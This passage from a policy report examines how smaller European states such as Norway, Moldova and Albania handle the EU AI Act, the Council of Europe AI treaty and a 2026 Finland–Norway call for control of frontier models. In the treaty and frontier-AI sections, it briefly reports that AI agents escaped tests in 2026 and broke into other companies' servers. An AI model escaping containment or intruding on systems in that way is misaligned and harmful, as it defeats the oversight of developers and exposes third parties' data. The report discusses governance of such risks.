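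Iceland is further behind. Cabas Arráiz found that in September 2026 it had still not defined how it would govern AI. Liechtenstein sends its Office for Financial Market Innovation and Digitalisation to the AI Board. That suits a country with a large financial sector and very few officials, but the office's staff would also have to learn about medical devices and recruitment software. The AI Act does not bind companies on either country's market, because both are waiting for the same Joint Committee decision as Norway.

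### Who would supervise a frontier model in Norway?

Inside the EU, the AI Office would do it. But the EEA Agreement normally avoids giving EU institutions direct power over the three EFTA states that belong to it. Those states set up the EFTA Surveillance Authority to monitor the agreement, and it usually carries out for them the tasks that EU law gives to the Commission. Lawyers call this the two-pillar system.

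The two sides have not published a decision on which body would supervise models. In the note that Europalov reproduces, Norway's ministry concluded only that the articles on the Commission's powers over models, and Article 75 on systems built by a model's developer, would need adaptation. It last updated the note in December 2024. The amendment has since made the AI Office's powers under Article 75 exclusive, which makes the decision harder.

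Existing EEA arrangements offer three ways to solve it.

| Arrangement | Where the EEA uses it | What it would mean for a frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| EFTA Surveillance Authority decides on the basis of an EU body's draft | Financial supervision | AI Office investigates; the Authority issues the order or fine for the EFTA states |
| EU body's decision applies directly | Binding decisions of the European Data Protection Board | AI Office decides for all 30 countries |
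| Each state adopts a matching national decision | Authorisation of new medicines | Nkom and its counterparts repeat the AI Office's decision |

The first arrangement goes back to a political agreement between finance ministers in October 2014, which the EEA Joint Committee (2026) still cites when it adds new financial laws. The agreement was partly a response to Norway's constitution. Norway's parliament can transfer public powers by a three-quarters majority, but only to an organisation that Norway belongs to, so not to the EU. It can approve a transfer to an EU body by a simple majority only if the effects are minor.

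Hardly any Norwegian organisation develops general-purpose models, so Norway could argue that the effects here would be minor. But a foreign authority that can demand a company's source code and fine it 3% of its turnover has considerable power over the few that do. Norway's National Library and several universities, for example, have trained language models.

Who signed the order would make little practical difference to OpenAI or Google. The EFTA Surveillance Authority would need the AI Office's technical findings either way, because hiring its own model testers for three countries with about six million people would make little sense. The arrangement would matter mainly if the Authority and the AI Office disagreed. A separate signature would let the Authority ask questions or delay, but it has no obvious reason to protect an American company from a decision that already applies across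 the EU.

Until the act becomes part of the EEA agreement, the AI Office's orders apply only in the EU. If the Office made OpenAI reduce a risk in a model, Norwegians would probably benefit too, because the company would be unlikely to maintain a riskier version for them. But if the Office banned the model from the EU market, OpenAI could legally keep selling it in Norway.

Nkom will get some indirect influence once Norway has its law. In its response to the government, Nkom expected national supervision to focus on high-risk systems but noted that this could indirectly cover general-purpose models built into them. Like Slovenia's authority in the Ljubljana example, Nkom could act against the product but could not change the model.

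### Seats without votes

All three EEA EFTA states sit on the AI Board as observers. The European Commission's *Attendance List* (2024) for the meeting of 10 September 2024 lists them as permanent observers, almost two years before the AI Office could enforce the rules on models. Norway's digitalisation ministry represented it at the meeting, while Iceland's diplomatic mission in Brussels attended on its behalf.

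Candidate countries have also started to join the European AI Board as observers. Ukraine asked for observer status in March 2025 and attended its first high-level meeting that October, according to *Ukraine joins the European AI Board* (2025), from the country's Ministry of Digital Transformation. Digital Watch's *EU AI Board reviews AI Act implementation and tech sovereignty agenda* reports that Cyprus, while chairing the Board in the first half of 2026, announced that Moldova had become an observer too.

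Observer status is not automatic. When the secretariats of two European Parliament committees asked for it in March 2025, Board members had questions and decided to analyse the request further, according to minutes published by the European Commission. Moldova, a country of 2.4 million people, has the observer status that these secretariats were not granted immediately.

Observers hear the same briefings on new models and incidents as the members, and can explain problems that others may share. Ukraine used its first meeting to present its plans for adopting the AI Act. But observers cannot vote on the Board's opinions. For a small administration, the main benefit is learning how others interpret the act before having to apply it.

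### How the EU checks a candidate's laws

The EU checks in several ways whether a candidate's law matches its own. The first is **screening**, in which Commission officials explain the EU rules and the candidate's officials then present their own legislation and its gaps. The negotiations divide EU law into 35 chapters, most grouped into six clusters. AI comes mainly under Chapter 10, on digital transformation and media, although product safety and fundamental rights belong to other chapters.

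The member states must agree unanimously to open a cluster of chapters, and again to close a chapter provisionally once the candidate has met its benchmarks. Malta or Bulgaria can therefore block a candidate alone, a power that no smaller member state has over the AI Act itself. Such vetoes are rarely about the chapter's subject. Bulgaria, for example, has held up North Macedonia for years over history, language and the rights of Bulgarians there.

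Every autumn the Commission publishes a report on each candidate country, grading its preparation and its progress over the past year. The 2025 reports came out on 4 November. The Commission grades each chapter as a whole, and Chapter 10 covers telecoms, public broadcasting and online services as well as AI legislation. A government could therefore pass a thorough AI law, or ignore the subject for another year, without changing its grade.

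Money is the most immediate incentive. The EU has set aside up to €6 billion in grants and loans for the Western Balkans for 2024 to 2027, and about €1.9 billion for Moldova for 2025 to 2027. It pays most of this in instalments as each government completes the steps in its agreed "reform agenda". The European Parliament's July resolution, *2025 Commission report on Moldova* (2026), refers to both the Commission's annual report and the reform agenda. A government receives such money for an AI law only if its agenda includes the law as a step.

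### When governments comply

Political scientists have studied this system since the EU's enlargement to central and eastern Europe. In *Governance by conditionality* (2004), Frank Schimmelfennig and Ulrich Sedelmeier proposed the "external incentives model", in which a government adopts an EU rule if the reward outweighs the drawbacks at home. They expected adoption to depend on how clear the condition is, how large the reward is and how soon it comes, how credible the EU's promises and threats are, and how many people at home can block the change.

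A simplified version of the model is

p × R > C

where R is the value of the reward, C is the domestic cost of adopting the rule, and p is how much compliance raises the chance of getting the reward. If the EU would admit the country anyway, or would refuse it anyway, p is zero and the size of the reward makes no difference.

North Macedonia changed its name in 2019 to end a dispute with Greece, but France and later Bulgaria then blocked the start of its EU membership negotiations. A Macedonian politician who is asked to do something unpopular for the EU now has good reason to doubt that the promised reward will follow.

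The model predicts that candidate countries will pass an AI law when a benchmark or a payment specifically requires one, and will spend as little as possible on enforcing it. Passing the law is politically easy because these countries have no frontier developers to lobby against it. But p is also very small, since no member state is likely to admit or reject Montenegro because of its AI legislation.

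Gerda Falkner and Oliver Treib later found much the same pattern in *Three Worlds of Compliance or Four?* (2008), which examined how Czechia, Hungary, Slovakia and Slovenia applied three EU directives on working time and equal treatment. All four had put the directives into national law fairly well, but their courts, labour inspectorates and civil society were too weak to make employers follow them. Falkner and Treib called this a "world of dead letters". Ireland and Italy also belonged to it, so the problem is not limited to countries that joined late.

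Sedelmeier's *After conditionality* (2008) seems to suggest the opposite. It found that the new members had a better record than the old ones in the Commission's infringement cases, even though the EU could no longer threaten to keep them out. But the Commission can much more easily notice that a country has not passed a law than that its inspectors never visit anyone, so a country could do well in Sedelmeier's data and still belong to Falkner and Treib's world of dead letters.

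Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier revisited their model in 2020 and concluded that it still explained a good deal, including why the EU had less influence in south-eastern Europe, where membership had become a less credible prospect. None of these studies is about AI, but an AI authority needs rarer skills than a labour inspectorate, so there is no reason to expect AI rules to be enforced better.

Serbia's data protection law, passed in 2018, is a closer comparison. It copies much of the GDPR but set the maximum fine for a company at two million dinars (about €17,000), while the GDPR allows up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover. If a candidate country copied the AI Act's duties but set fines at this level, its law would look complete in a screening report but would do little to deter the provider of a frontier model.

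### Five smaller candidates

Montenegro, Albania, Serbia, Moldova and North Macedonia are all smaller states, and by the end of 2025 they had reached very different stages.

| Country | Population (millions) | Negotiations at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Montenegro | 0.6 | All chapters open; 12 provisionally closed, including Chapter 10 |
| Albania | 2.4 | All six clusters open; no chapter closed |
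| Serbia | 6.6 | 22 chapters open, but not Chapter 10; two provisionally closed |
| Moldova | 2.4 | Screening finished; no cluster open |
| North Macedonia | 1.8 | Screening finished; no cluster open |

None of the five had a general AI law in force at that point. They had produced strategies, guidelines and white papers, which can help prepare a law but do not give anyone the power to fine a company.

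**Montenegro** was the closest to membership, with a target of joining in 2028. The EU provisionally closed its Chapter 10, the main digital chapter, in December 2024, four months after the AI Act came into force. Montenegro had no AI law, so a country can evidently close the chapter without one. The member states can reopen it if Montenegro does not keep up with new EU law. The AI Act will in any case apply directly from the day Montenegro joins.

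**Serbia** has adopted more formal AI policy. It published its first AI strategy in 2019, ethical guidelines in 2023 and a second strategy, for 2025 to 2030, in January 2025. The government also appointed a working group in 2024 to draft an AI law. Since 2021, the Commission has considered Serbia ready to open the cluster that includes Chapter 10, but some member states have refused for reasons that progress on AI would not address, such as Serbia's relations with Russia and the state of its democracy.

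**Albania's** government has been more interested in using AI than in regulating it. In 2023 Prime Minister Edi Rama announced a plan to use ChatGPT to help align Albanian law with EU law. In September 2025 he presented Diella, a virtual assistant built with Microsoft on an OpenAI model, as a "minister" for public procurement, though the formal decree made Rama responsible for setting it up. Under the AI Act, the Albanian state would be a deployer of this system and possibly its provider. The Act does not list public procurement as a high-risk use.

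**Moldova** has a white paper on AI and data governance but no AI law yet. According to Media Azi's *#EUexplained. Artificial Intelligence*, the law will set the deadlines, provide for a national authority and introduce penalties once parliament adopts it. Moldova has a seat on the AI Board and is joining other EU bodies early too. A joint statement from June 2026, published by the Council of the EU, welcomes it as an observer in the EU's networks against corruption and for crime prevention.

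**North Macedonia** set up a ministry for digital transformation in 2024, so it has an obvious office to prepare an AI law. It has less reason to hurry than the others because such a law would not unblock its EU accession negotiations, which cannot move on until parliament changes the constitution to mention the Bulgarian minority.

### Ukraine as a contrast

Ukraine had one of Europe's largest populations before Russia's full-scale invasion, and it still has several times as many people as Serbia. If size gave candidate countries influence over AI rules before accession, Ukraine should have more influence than Moldova.

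It got its seat on the AI Board several months before Moldova but has no more rights there, and it has not moved much faster on legislation. A 2024 government white paper proposed starting with voluntary tools, such as codes of conduct and a sandbox, and passing a law modelled on the AI Act later. In October 2025 the ministry was still presenting plans for adopting the act, with help from an EU-funded programme.

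Ukraine has more to offer as a partner. It has extensive experience of military AI, which other governments want to learn from, although the AI Act excludes military systems. It has also added an AI assistant, launched with Google's Gemini, to Diia, the app millions of Ukrainians use for public services. Google has more reason to listen to a customer of that size than to Montenegro. But this influence comes from Ukraine's market, and the government had it before becoming an observer in Brussels.

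### What these governments can still decide

The most obvious choice for these states is timing. Montenegro might sensibly wait, because the EU regulation would replace any AI law it passed now upon accession. But a regulator that starts work on accession day will have no experience, and Ireland's data protection authority needed years to learn how to handle large cases. A short law that creates the authority and leaves most duties for later would avoid much of the duplication. Norway has the same kind of choice, although it cannot incorporate the act without the agreement of the EU, Iceland and Liechtenstein.

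Until a country adopts the AI Act, it is freer than any EU member to write its own rules for frontier models. Norway could in principle require developers to report dangerous incidents to Nkom, as long as it respected the EEA's general rules on free trade. Once the AI Act enters the EEA agreement, its common rules will leave little room for national duties on model providers. Montenegro has even more legal freedom, but if it demanded special tests from Anthropic, the company could stop offering its models to a market of 600,000 people.

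Governments also choose the **design of the authority**. They can use an existing regulator, as Norway has, or set up a new one, and they decide how much technical expertise to fund. These choices affect frontier models only through the products built on them.

Norway has more room to set **stricter rules for the public sector**. Police and criminal justice fall largely outside the EEA Agreement, so Norway can decide how far to adopt those parts of the act. It could also choose weaker rules for its police than the EU's, which Sweden, as an EU member, could not. Norway's data protection authority wanted the government to adopt those parts in full and add a national ban on remote biometric identification, according to MLex's *Norway’s DPA proposes stronger safeguards in AI Law, ban on biometric recognition* (2025). These are proposals so far, and they concern face recognition rather than frontier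 models.

The AI Act also lets countries keep or introduce laws and collective agreements that protect workers better. On 2 October 2026, the Norwegian government and eight labour and employer organisations agreed to involve employees when introducing AI, according to Xinhua's *Norway reaches agreement with labor, employer groups on workplace AI use* (2026). The agreement is not a law, but it runs until the end of 2029 and will be overseen by a group that includes the parties, government agencies and researchers. Most of the candidate countries' strategies lack such oversight.

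A government can also set conditions as a customer. Albania could ask Microsoft for test results on the model behind Diella, or for the right to switch to another model, without passing any AI law. This is one of the few choices that affect frontier models directly, though only for the government's own use. A small state will often have to accept the supplier's standard contract.

**Early participation** is the other choice that affects these models. When the AI Office was preparing the code of practice for general-purpose AI in 2024, Tung urged Norwegian companies, experts and public bodies to respond to its consultation, arguing that Norway now had a chance to influence how the EU's rules would treat these models (Digi.no's *Kjøreregler for store KI-modeller*). Participants didn't need a vote in the Council. But hundreds of companies, academics and campaign groups also took part, and no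 public record links a passage in the final code to Norway. A Norwegian official with a good argument about model testing had roughly the same chance of being heard as a well-prepared university department in Oslo.

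## The Council of Europe treaty on AI

Norway and Moldova can only observe on the AI Board, but both are full members of the Council of Europe and helped negotiate its treaty on AI. *Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (Marcu, 2024) calls it the first binding treaty on AI. The treaty covers AI's effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe adopted it in May 2024 and opened it for signature in Vilnius that September. It was still not in force in December 2026, because only the EU had ratified it.

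### What a party must do

A framework convention sets general duties and lets each state decide how to meet them. The treaty text (Council of Europe, 2024) contains five main kinds of duty.

- **Principles.** A party's laws and policies must protect dignity, equality and privacy in the use of AI, and provide for transparency, accountability and reliability.
- **Remedies.** Where an AI system could significantly affect human rights, people must be able to get enough information to contest its decisions and must have an authority to complain to.
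- **Risk management.** Each party needs measures to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, including tests before first use "where appropriate". It must also consider whether any uses call for a ban or a moratorium.
- **Oversight.** At least one independent body must check compliance, and it must have the necessary powers, expertise and resources.
- **Reporting.** A party reports to the Conference of the Parties, the treaty's governing body, within two years of joining and periodically after that.

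Most of these articles require parties to "adopt or maintain" measures, so a state with suitable laws may not need new ones. Guidance and other non-binding measures can also count, according to the treaty's explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024). Suppose a benefits office in Chișinău used software to decide who gets housing support. Moldova would have to ensure that a rejected applicant could learn enough to challenge the decision, but its existing administrative law might already do that.

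### The choice over private companies

Parties must apply the treaty to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other companies, including frontier developers selling to the public, Article 3 only requires a party to "address risks and impacts" in line with the treaty's purpose. A party can either apply the treaty's principles and obligations to these companies in full or take "other appropriate measures". Each party announces its choice in a declaration when it signs or ratifies, and can change it at any time.

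According to the Council of Europe's explanatory report, the second option doesn't necessarily require legislation, and voluntary measures may be enough. A government could therefore try to meet its obligation by pointing to safety promises that OpenAI and Google had already made.

Norway chose on the day it signed to apply the treaty's principles and obligations in full to companies, while Ukraine chose other measures. In its declaration, reproduced in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, the EU promises to apply the principles and obligations to companies through the AI Act. The declaration refers to companies that place AI systems on the EU market, make them available or use them there. It does not mention developing them, so it adds little for a model that a company is still training in California.

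### Security, defence and research

The treaty does not cover national defence. Parties also need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, even when a private company carries them out, though international human rights law still applies. The treaty does cover ordinary police work and the civilian uses of systems that also have security uses.

The exclusion for research is narrower. It covers work on systems that are not yet available for use, unless the testing has the "potential to interfere with human rights, democracy and the rule of law". When AI agents escape a test and break into another company's servers, they may expose personal data and so interfere with the right to privacy. The treaty would therefore probably cover tests like those behind the 2026 break-ins, but lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act does.

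The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) overlooked this difference and treated the research exclusions in the two laws as equivalent. The difference could matter in the EU once the treaty is in force, because treaties that the EU has concluded bind its institutions, and the Court of Justice interprets EU legislation in line with them where the wording allows. The Commission could then cite the treaty to support its view that developers must manage risks during internal tests, although the word "any" in the AI Act's exclusion for testing leaves a court little room for interpretation.

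### How governments negotiated the treaty

The Council of Europe has 46 member states, and officials from smaller ones led the work on the treaty throughout. Gregor Strojin of Slovenia chaired the committee that studied the case for a treaty from 2019 to 2021, and Thomas Schneider of Switzerland chaired the committee that negotiated the text from 2022 to March 2024.

Eleven non-member states, including the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel, also took part, as did 68 representatives of civil society and industry. The United States was formally only an observer, but most frontier AI developers are American, so the other governments had good reason to make concessions to keep its support.

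The United States wanted the treaty to bind public bodies and let each state decide whether to include companies. Britain, Canada and Japan took a similar line. The European Commission, which negotiated for the EU, wanted the treaty to cover companies, as the AI Act does. A draft from December 2023, reproduced in Digital Policy Alert's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, still had competing versions of some passages in brackets, including one on data protection. The final compromise let each state decide whether to apply the treaty's obligations to companies, but gave every party some duty to deal with risks from them.

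It is harder to establish what the smaller states wanted, because those in the EU spoke mainly through the Commission and their own positions rarely became public. Norway's declaration suggests that it favoured full coverage of companies, whereas Switzerland's government described the treaty in February 2025 as applying mainly to state bodies. Smaller states evidently did not act as a bloc, and there is no good evidence that any of them wrote the compromise. As chair, Schneider may have helped to broker it, but wording that both the United States and the EU could accept was not necessarily what Switzerland wanted.

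Stoyanova also stresses this setting in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, arguing that it shaped how the treaty covers both public authorities and private actors.

The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, which brings together members of the national parliaments of all 46 member countries, had always held that the treaty should cover private companies. It welcomed the final draft but regretted that it did not cover companies and public bodies equally, which CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty* describes as a potentially significant loophole. According to Digital Watch's *Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe calls for comprehensive application*, the Assembly then urged member states to apply the treaty fully to companies. Its opinion was only advisory, and by October 2026 Norway was the only state to have committed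 to this in a declaration.

### Signatures and ratifications

On 23 October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database listed 21 signatories to the treaty and one ratification. The Council of Europe (2026) had also reported 21 signatories when Albania signed in June.

| When they signed | Signatories |
|---|---|
| 5 September 2024 | Andorra, Georgia, Iceland, Israel, Moldova, Norway, San Marino, United Kingdom, United States, EU |
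| November 2024 to May 2025 | Montenegro, Canada, Japan, Liechtenstein, Switzerland, Ukraine |
| September 2025 to June 2026 | Uruguay, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Armenia, North Macedonia, Albania |

Fifteen of the nineteen Council of Europe members outside the EU have signed the treaty. Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia and Türkiye have not. Thirteen of the fifteen signatories are smaller states, but none of the thirteen had ratified it more than two years after it opened for signature in Vilnius. A signature mainly commits a government not to undermine the treaty before deciding whether to join.

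At the signing ceremony, Marija Pejčinović Burić, then secretary general of the Council of Europe, said she hoped ratifications would follow quickly, Eunews reported. The first came twenty months later, when the EU ratified the treaty on 15 May 2026 at a ministerial meeting in Chișinău, according to the Council of Europe (2026). Its treaty office's log, *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026), also records the ratification.

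The treaty needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe members. Once it has them, it enters into force on the first day of the month after a three-month wait. If the fifth ratification came on 10 January 2027, for example, the treaty would enter into force on 1 May. It had only one ratification in late October 2026, so it could not enter into force before February 2027.

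The treaty therefore needs four more ratifications to enter into force, and at least three must come from Council of Europe member states, because the EU is not a member. Smaller states could supply all four, for example Iceland, Andorra, Liechtenstein and San Marino, which together have fewer than 600,000 people.

Several websites wrongly report that the treaty entered into force on 1 November 2025. One example is an August 2025 update to *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* (Werner, 2024), which names the United Kingdom, France and Norway among the countries that had ratified it. The United Kingdom and Norway had signed but not ratified it, and France had done neither.

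### Why Denmark cannot ratify

France has not signed because the EU joined on behalf of all its members. According to the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026), the treaty covers much the same ground as the AI Act, so joining it could affect the EU's common rules. In such cases EU law gives the Union exclusive competence, meaning only the Union may conclude the agreement. Member states such as Denmark and Malta therefore cannot ratify the treaty separately, although it will bind them through the EU.

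No single government could have blocked this, because the Council decides on such agreements by qualified majority. The Parliament also had to consent, and did so in March 2026 by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

In the Conference of the Parties, the Commission will speak and vote for the EU. Each member state may send one representative as part of the EU delegation. Before the Conference adopts something with legal effects, the Council of the EU must decide the Union's position, based on a proposal from the Commission. The Council should also be involved in preparing other positions. A Maltese official who wants the EU to raise an issue in Strasbourg must therefore first persuade the Commission and enough other governments in Brussels. The Commission must avoid discussing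 national security.

The EU wants 27 votes, one for each member state, but the number is not yet settled. If all 21 signatories became parties and each of the others had one vote, the EU would have 27 of the 47 votes, a majority by itself. Britain or Switzerland might reasonably object to taking part in a body that a single party could control. The Conference must adopt its rules of procedure by consensus within a year of the treaty's entry into force, so one persistent objection would stop the EU's plan.

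If the EU fails to get its 27 votes, the Council of the European Union wants the Commission to propose letting member states join the treaty alongside the Union. Smaller members could then get their own seats, but they would still have to respect the EU's exclusive competence. Danish officials, for example, could address the meeting directly but could hardly vote against the common position.

Denmark keeps one separate role as a member of the Committee of Ministers, which must approve any amendment to the treaty. All 46 members of the Council of Europe sit on the committee, but EU members still have a duty to cooperate loyally with the Union there.

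### A seat for San Marino

San Marino, with about 34,000 people, would have much more formal power. As a party, it could speak for itself, propose amendments and object to the rules of procedure. An amendment takes effect only when every party has accepted it, so San Marino alone could block one. It could also keep out a country that did not take part in the negotiations, because inviting one requires the parties' unanimous consent. EU members, including Germany, have neither of these blocking powers in their own right.

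Membership would also be cheap for Council of Europe states. According to a note from the organisation's treaty office (Council of Europe, 2025), its ordinary budget covers their share of the Conference's costs, while non-member parties must contribute separately.

These powers apply only to the treaty. San Marino could veto a change to a paragraph on risk management, but not a company's release of a model. The same rule makes it harder for smaller states to strengthen the treaty, because any other party could block their amendment.

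### Does the treaty give leverage over frontier models?

If Iceland ratified the treaty and then feared that a new OpenAI model could help criminals attack its hospitals, it would still need a national law to make OpenAI test or restrict the model. The treaty would bind Iceland, not the company, and Iceland does not need a treaty to pass such a law. It could complain to the United States if that country had also ratified. But the United States could have chosen "other appropriate measures" for companies, and the treaty provides only for negotiation or other peaceful means of settling a dispute.

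A smaller state inside the EU gains even less. The EU implements the treaty exclusively through the AI Act and its other laws, so Latvia's market surveillance authority had the same powers over frontier models after the EU's ratification as before. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, exaggerated when she greeted the signing with the words "The European Artificial Intelligence Act goes global", because the treaty has no counterpart to the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. The Council of Europe's explanatory report mentions building a model only as one stage in the life of an AI system.

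The treaty is more likely to give a state leverage when the government is the customer. States can choose how to cover private companies, but that choice does not extend to companies acting for a public authority, and the explanatory report expressly includes contracts and procurement. If Albania ratified, it would need enough documentation about Diella, its virtual assistant for public procurement, for people to contest decisions that the system had substantially informed. Albanian officials could then tell Microsoft that they needed the information to meet an international obligation. Microsoft could still refuse, but Albania would have a good reason to look for another supplier.

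Parties must also exchange relevant information "as appropriate", including on risks that have arisen in research or in the private sector. Iceland could use this duty to ask the EU what the AI Office had learned from the 2026 break-ins. The Office has to protect trade secrets, so it might share only a summary. A government without its own model testers might still learn something from the summary that it could not find out alone.

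Norway could also use its seat to ask whether the EU, by relying on the AI Act, covers dangerous tests conducted before a model's release. The Conference could then recommend an interpretation of the research exclusion. The recommendation would not be binding, but parties should take it into account in good faith. It might have some influence on the EU institutions, especially if the EU had voted for it.

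None of this includes the power to inspect, restrict or withdraw a model. The Council of Europe also signed a cooperation agreement on human rights and AI directly with Microsoft in October 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). Microsoft's participation is voluntary, so the agreement can't replace a regulator.

### Is the enforcement too weak?

The treaty is easy to criticise because it has no fines, inspectors or court of its own, and individuals cannot bring complaints under it to the Conference of the Parties. Each government reports on its own performance. In March 2024 the European Data Protection Supervisor, whose office had been part of the EU's delegation, warned that the provisions were so general and largely declaratory that countries would apply them differently.

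Defenders reply that the treaty is not the only safeguard. All 46 members of the Council of Europe are already subject to the European Court of Human Rights, whose judgments are binding. The Court can also hold a state responsible for failing to protect someone from a private person or company. In *K.U. v. Finland* (2008), someone had posted a sexual advertisement on a dating site in the name of a 12-year-old boy. Finnish law did not let the police make the internet provider identify the person who posted it, and the Court found that Finland had violated the boy's right to private life.

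The Court also uses other treaties to interpret the European Convention on Human Rights, sometimes including ones the state concerned has not ratified. It could therefore cite the AI treaty in a case about a chatbot or a benefits system.

This is a serious answer to the complaint that the treaty has no court, but it works slowly and indirectly. The judgment came nine years after the advertisement appeared in 1999. The Court rules only against states, so someone harmed by a frontier model would have to show that Norway, for example, had failed to provide adequate protection. Norway might then change its law, but OpenAI would not be a party to the case.

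Equality bodies, ombudsmen and data protection authorities can act sooner. The treaty requires parties to promote cooperation between these bodies and any new AI supervisor. It also requires oversight bodies to have enough expertise and resources, which a small regulator can cite when it asks its finance ministry for staff. In September 2026, the Council of Europe's *How can we detect AI systems contributing to discrimination?* announced a tool the Council had funded to help people detect discrimination by algorithms and seek redress. The announcement links the tool to Belgium, Finland and Portugal, all smaller EU states that cannot join the treaty separately.

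The most practical aid is HUDERIA, a four-part method for assessing an AI system's effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The committee that negotiated the treaty adopted HUDERIA in November 2024.

1. **Context.** The assessors examine what the system does, where an organisation will use it and whom it could affect, and decide whether a fuller assessment is necessary.
2. **Consultation.** They identify the people affected and ask for their views.
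3. **Risk and impact.** They judge how serious each possible harm would be, how many people it would affect, whether anyone could reverse it and how likely it is.
4. **Mitigation.** They plan how to prevent or reduce the harms and how people can get a remedy, then review the assessment as the system or its use changes.

In the example from Chișinău, assessors might find that the software often rejects people with irregular incomes. They would talk to applicants, estimate how many could lose their homes, and perhaps require an official to check every rejection. A small administration could do this without having access to the model's weights or inventing its own method.

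The treaty requires parties to have measures for managing risk, but they do not have to use HUDERIA. HUDERIA is also easier to apply to a benefits system than to a frontier model with thousands of possible uses. Interviews with affected people will not reveal whether a model can break into computer networks, for example. That requires testing the model, and most small states would still depend on the developer, the AI Office or another country's specialists to do it.

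## Joint initiatives by smaller states on frontier AI

In September 2026, the leaders of Norway and Finland published an appeal for tighter control of frontier models. The two countries together have about 11 million people and no frontier developer. Seven weeks later, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed a declaration in Paris that cites the appeal, though neither text is legally binding.

### The Finland–Norway call

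On 16 September, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared AI to the arms industry (Digi.no, *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet*, 2026). He argued that governments would have stepped in if three heads of arms companies had warned that they were losing control of what they made. Støre looked for allies by text message. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, agreed within ten minutes, according to *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026).

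Støre and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, published the call on 21 September, at the start of the UN General Assembly's week for heads of government. AI agents had broken into outside companies' systems that summer. *Støre med internasjonalt KI-initiativ* (Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen, 2026) notes that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had also called for slower development, with the support of OpenAI's Sam Altman.

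The leaders make three requests in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026).

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols that include mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation. Qualified evaluators should have enough access to assess the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. They should also make sure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluations.
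3. UN members should build on existing international mechanisms and explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross certain capability thresholds.

The signatories commit to very little. They address their call for mandatory tests to companies, but don't promise to pass a law that would make them mandatory. They ask UN members only to "explore" an institution, and leave open who would set the thresholds. This vague wording probably helped a very mixed group of governments agree within days.

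### Who signed and who did not

| Group | Signatories on 21 September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Smaller European states (8) | Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Moldova, Norway |
| Other European states (4) | Germany, the Netherlands, Spain, Türkiye |
| States outside Europe (8) | Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, United Arab Emirates |
| EU institution | European Commission |

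That makes 20 countries, since Finland's president and prime minister both signed. A day later, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) put the number at 21. Either another country had joined or the count included Finland twice. Other leaders could still sign, so the total may have grown since.

The eight smaller European states together have about 29 million people, fewer than Poland. Fifteen of the EU's twenty smaller members were not on the first list. The absent states included Sweden and Lithuania, which work closely with Norway and Finland on many other subjects. Sweden had held a general election eight days earlier, which may explain its absence.

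Stanciuc pointed out that the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India also did not sign. Nearly all the most advanced AI developers are based in the United States and China. But a missing signature did not always mean opposition. France had asked the UN Security Council to discuss AI, and Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wanted to broker a global agreement during his country's 2027 presidency of the G20, a forum of large economies. Neither Norway nor Finland is a G20 member, so Norway would need an invitation to take part, while the EU would represent Finland.

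### The Commission's support and American opposition

Ursula von der Leyen signed for the Commission. Her signature gave smaller EU states something to quote, though it did not add to the Commission's powers over frontier models. If Latvia wanted the AI Office to pass on an incident report, for example, it could point out that the Commission's president had called for sharing such reports.

The American government had rejected global AI governance well before the call. In June, Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg urged governments to approach AI "through the lens of opportunity" instead of restriction (IANS, *US rejects global AI governance*, 2026). During the UN week in September, President Trump called AI oversight a "globalist scheme" (Roytburg, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*, 2026). *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) observed that Trump's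 wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" contrasted even with the position of China's leader, Xi Jinping. China did not oppose international oversight as long as it was within the UN (The Irish Times, *Are global controls needed for AI?*, 2026).

American opposition hurts the proposal for an international institution most. Inspectors could verify a limit on training only by examining data centres or company records, many of which are in the United States. Testing and incident reporting are easier to arrange without the US government, because companies can agree to them on their own.

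### At the United Nations

The Security Council discussed AI on 23 September. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), a review by New York University's Center on International Cooperation, found AI "everywhere" in that week's meetings. Three signatories of the call, Denmark, Latvia and Bahrain, held elected seats on the Council at the time, and Latvia keeps its seat until the end of 2027. They could raise the subject and help to draft a text, but the United States can veto any binding resolution.

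Smaller states have a better chance in the General Assembly, where Iceland's vote counts as much as China's and no state has a veto. In 2025 the Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance, whose first co-chairs were the ambassadors of Estonia and El Salvador. It appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026, although the United States voted against. The panel and the Dialogue are the most obvious "existing mechanisms" for the call's supporters to build on. The Assembly could create a larger body in the same way, but it could not compel OpenAI to give that body access to its models.

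### The Paris declaration

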